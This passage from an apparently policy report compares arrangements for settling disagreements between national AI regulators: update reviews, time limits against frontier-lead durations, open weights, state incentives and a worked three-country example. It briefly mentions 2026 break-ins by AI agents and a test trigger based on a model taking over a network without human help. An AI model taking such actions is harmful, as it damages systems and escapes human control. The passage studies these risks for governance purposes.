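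EU medicines law sorts updates into minor changes, which need little or no prior review, and major ones, which need fresh approval. An AI evaluator could similarly repeat a short set of tests after each update and start a full review only if the scores moved by more than a fixed amount. In the earlier example of 20 models with four versions each, full 30-day reviews would take 2,400 team-days a year. If only the first version of each model got a full review and the 60 updates got two-day checks, the total would be 720 team-days, plus any full reviews the checks triggered.

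The evaluator also needs a legal right to access models before release. Without that right, a developer can leave the evaluator out, as Anthropic left out Britain's institute with Mythos 5.1.

### Finishing in time

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its index of general capability. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

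The time limits in earlier sections look long by comparison:

| Procedure | Time limit, with extensions | In seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| ECB objection to a bank licence | 20 working days | 0.6 |
| Review under the American AI Security Act (a bill) | 60 days | 1.2 |
| European Data Protection Board's ruling on a dispute | About 75 days | 1.5 |
| EU review of a national ban on a prohibited AI practice | 90 days | 1.8 |
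| Medicines dispute, up to the EMA committee's opinion | 120 days | 2.4 |
| EU review of a national ban on an AI system for another breach | 9 months | 5.6 |
| Central licence for a medicine | 277 days | 5.7 |

Only the bank licence procedure fits within one lead, and the ECB has a head start there. Most of the other time limits exclude the initial investigation, which took most of the time in the WhatsApp case.

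The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes. People also keep using a model after a better one appears, so a late decision still protects some users. But if the dispute is about an ability that was new when the model came out, several other models may have it too by the time a ruling arrives nine months later.

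An evaluator could save time by starting before release, as the voluntary American process does with its 30 days of early access. It could also apply a decision to a developer's next model unless tests show a marked difference. Neither step would help much with a dispute that begins when users discover a fault months after launch.

### Remote models and published weights

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse connections from one country, as OpenAI did with Italy in 2023. Some people will get around the block with software that disguises their location, but most users probably won't. The developer can also withdraw the model everywhere within hours. Blocking by nationality is much harder, which is why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

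Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator can still stop companies from selling services built on the model and order websites to remove it. That would reduce ordinary use, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The difference also limits what a country gains by refusing a remote model. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. So if a country bans a closed model because of its capabilities, people there may be able to download something similar about four months later. Epoch AI's index measures general capability, and the delay for a specific skill such as hacking could be shorter or longer. If that delay is also about four months, a nine-month review of a national ban would finish about five months after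 the ban had lost much of its effect.

### Why states might obey

EU countries let central bodies overrule them on medicines and data protection because treaties oblige them to and because each country gains when the same decision binds its neighbours. Sovereign states have no comparable arrangement for AI, and the United States has rejected the idea.

A central body would benefit some countries far more than others. Suppose it blocks four dangerous releases a year, each of which would have done 3 units of harm to every country. A country with no frontier developer avoids 12 units of harm. If one country's companies built all four models and would have earned 10 units from each, that country avoids the same harm but loses 40 units in earnings. It would gain from joining only if it expected more than 10 units of harm at home from each release, or if the others paid it to take part.

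The country with the most to lose also controls access to the models. If it stays out, the remaining members can still exclude a model from their own markets, but they may have to judge it without early access and cannot stop its release elsewhere. A serious accident could make governments expect more harm and reconsider. So far, the American government has responded to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents by making a voluntary accord with developers, which gives no foreign body any power.

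### One model, three decisions

Suppose a developer in country A launches an online model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The regulators of countries A, B and C have read the same test results. A approves the model because companies need it to repair their own software. B refuses it because its power companies run old software that they can't repair quickly. C allows it only for businesses whose identity the developer has checked.

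B's refusal does not protect B very well, since anyone in A can use the model to attack B's power grid.

Suppose a central evaluator needs 30 days to test the model and prefers C's limits. The table shows what would happen under five arrangements, using time limits from earlier sections. National decisions stay in force until a ruling replaces them.

| Arrangement | Who may use the model at the end | After how long | Who can appeal |
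|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | Everyone in A, nobody in B, checked businesses in C, unless a regulator changes its mind | 30 days for the opinion | The developer, against B and C in their own courts; nobody can appeal against the opinion |
| Central final say | Checked businesses in all three countries | 60 days | The developer, and governments if the treaty allows it, in a court the treaty names |
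| Binding mediation | Whatever the regulators agree on; failing that, checked businesses in all three | Up to 60 days for talks, then 60 for a ruling | As above for a ruling; for a settlement, the developer in national courts |
| Conditional binding | Checked businesses in all three if the trigger applies; otherwise as under the advisory opinion | 30 days to check the trigger, then 60 for a ruling | As above for a ruling, including over whether the trigger applied |
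| Split between model and system | In each country, users of the products its regulator allows, with safeguards that the central body sets for the model | 60 days for the model, then each country's time for products | The developer, in the treaty court over the model; the maker of a product, in national courts |

The advisory opinion might persuade B to accept C's limits, but A has little reason to follow it, because the harm A would prevent by doing so falls mostly on B. If the central evaluator has the final say, B has to admit some users it wanted to keep out. B may still end up safer, because members of the public in A lose their access.

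Mediation lets the regulators trade concessions. Regulator A might accept limits for three months, and regulator B might drop its refusal, if the developer agrees to help B's power companies repair their software first. A central body that can only allow, limit or refuse the model could not order that arrangement.

Under conditional binding, if the trigger is a finding that people in one country could use the model to do serious damage in another, A and B will repeat their original argument, this time about whether the trigger has been met. The treaty could avoid this by using a test score as the trigger. For example, central decisions could bind if the model takes over an agreed test network without human help in more than 10% of runs.

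If the central body regulates the model and each country regulates the systems built on it, part of the disagreement moves to products. The central body could require the model to reject requests for attack code, and B could then decide whether its power companies may use a coding assistant built on the model. But B could also ban every product that uses the model, in effect restoring its original refusal. To prevent this, the treaty could borrow a rule from EU pesticide law and require B to show that conditions in its own territory create an unacceptable risk.

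If A's clearance lets the developer publish the weights on the first day, however, people in all three countries can download the model at least a month before any procedure in the table finishes. The treaty could deal with this by forbidding publication until the time for objections and rulings has passed. Suppose publishing an unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm and delaying a safe one does 10. If the procedure reliably catches unsafe models, the delay is worthwhile whenever more than about 1% of models are unsafe.

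### Which disagreements each arrangement can end

The regulators in the example had the same evidence but accepted different amounts of risk. With other causes of disagreement, the arrangements perform differently:

| Cause | Advisory opinion | Central final say | Binding mediation | Conditional binding | Split between model and system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Often enough | Yes | Yes, more slowly | Yes, if the trigger applies | Yes, for evidence about the model |
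| Different risk thresholds | Rarely | Yes, by overruling someone | Yes, by compromise or ruling | Yes, if the trigger applies | For the model only |
| Different legal tests | No | Only under laws the body applies | Only under laws the mediator applies | Only under laws the body applies | Only under the law on models |
| Different versions or dates | Yes, if it identifies the version | Yes, if the decision covers updates | Often too slow | Yes, if the trigger covers updates | For changes to the model |
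| National interest | No | Only if states obey | Sometimes, through a trade | Only if states obey | Rarely |

When regulators reach conflicting decisions because they used different evidence or assessed different versions of the model, an advisory opinion from the central evaluator is usually enough. Giving the evaluator the final say would help most when regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

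Even a binding decision can leave differences between legal tests in place. Italy, for example, can still restrict ChatGPT under the GDPR. A treaty on AI models would leave the same gap unless it also limited what countries could do under their privacy, copyright and national security laws, and few governments would agree to that.

The American restriction of Fable 5 shows how little these arrangements can do when a country acts in its national interest. A central evaluator could have confirmed that weaker models found the same software flaws, as Anthropic's tests suggested, and this might have embarrassed the Commerce Department into ending the restriction sooner. But a ruling against the department would have worked only if the United States had accepted the evaluator's authority over its export controls.

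### The case for leaving some decisions inconsistent

The discussion so far assumes that governments should want consistent decisions, but some inconsistency is legitimate because the same model can be more dangerous in one country than in another. B's old power grid is one reason, and language may be another. In the third joint exercise, the safer of the two agents passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language. Seah and colleagues had too few tasks to draw firm conclusions and suspected that translation errors explained part of the variation. Still, if safeguards work less well in some languages, two regulators with identical standards could correctly reach opposite decisions.

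Separate decisions can also limit the damage from a mistake. West German pharmacies sold thalidomide from 1957, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug. The United States had very few of the birth defects that thalidomide caused elsewhere. A single world regulator would have applied one decision to both countries, either exposing American families too or protecting German families as well.

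In the earlier example, each of five regulators wrongly clears 5% of unsafe models, so an unsafe model enters 0.25 countries on average. A single central body with the same error rate lets 5% of unsafe models into all five countries, which also averages 0.25. Centralising the decision leaves average exposure the same but replaces fairly frequent local failures with rarer ones that affect all five countries.

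Local failures are usually better if the harm stays local, as when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, because other countries can see what went wrong and act before it happens to them. A central body does much better at preventing harm that crosses borders, such as published weights helping someone attack a power grid, because the chance that at least one regulator clears the model is 5% with one central body and 22.6% with five independent regulators.

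Different national rules can also work as an experiment. If one country allows an AI tutor in schools and its neighbour doesn't, both can compare exam results a year later. They learn something only if they measure the same things and publish what they find. Developers will probably have replaced the model by then, but the findings about safeguards or teaching may still apply to the next one.
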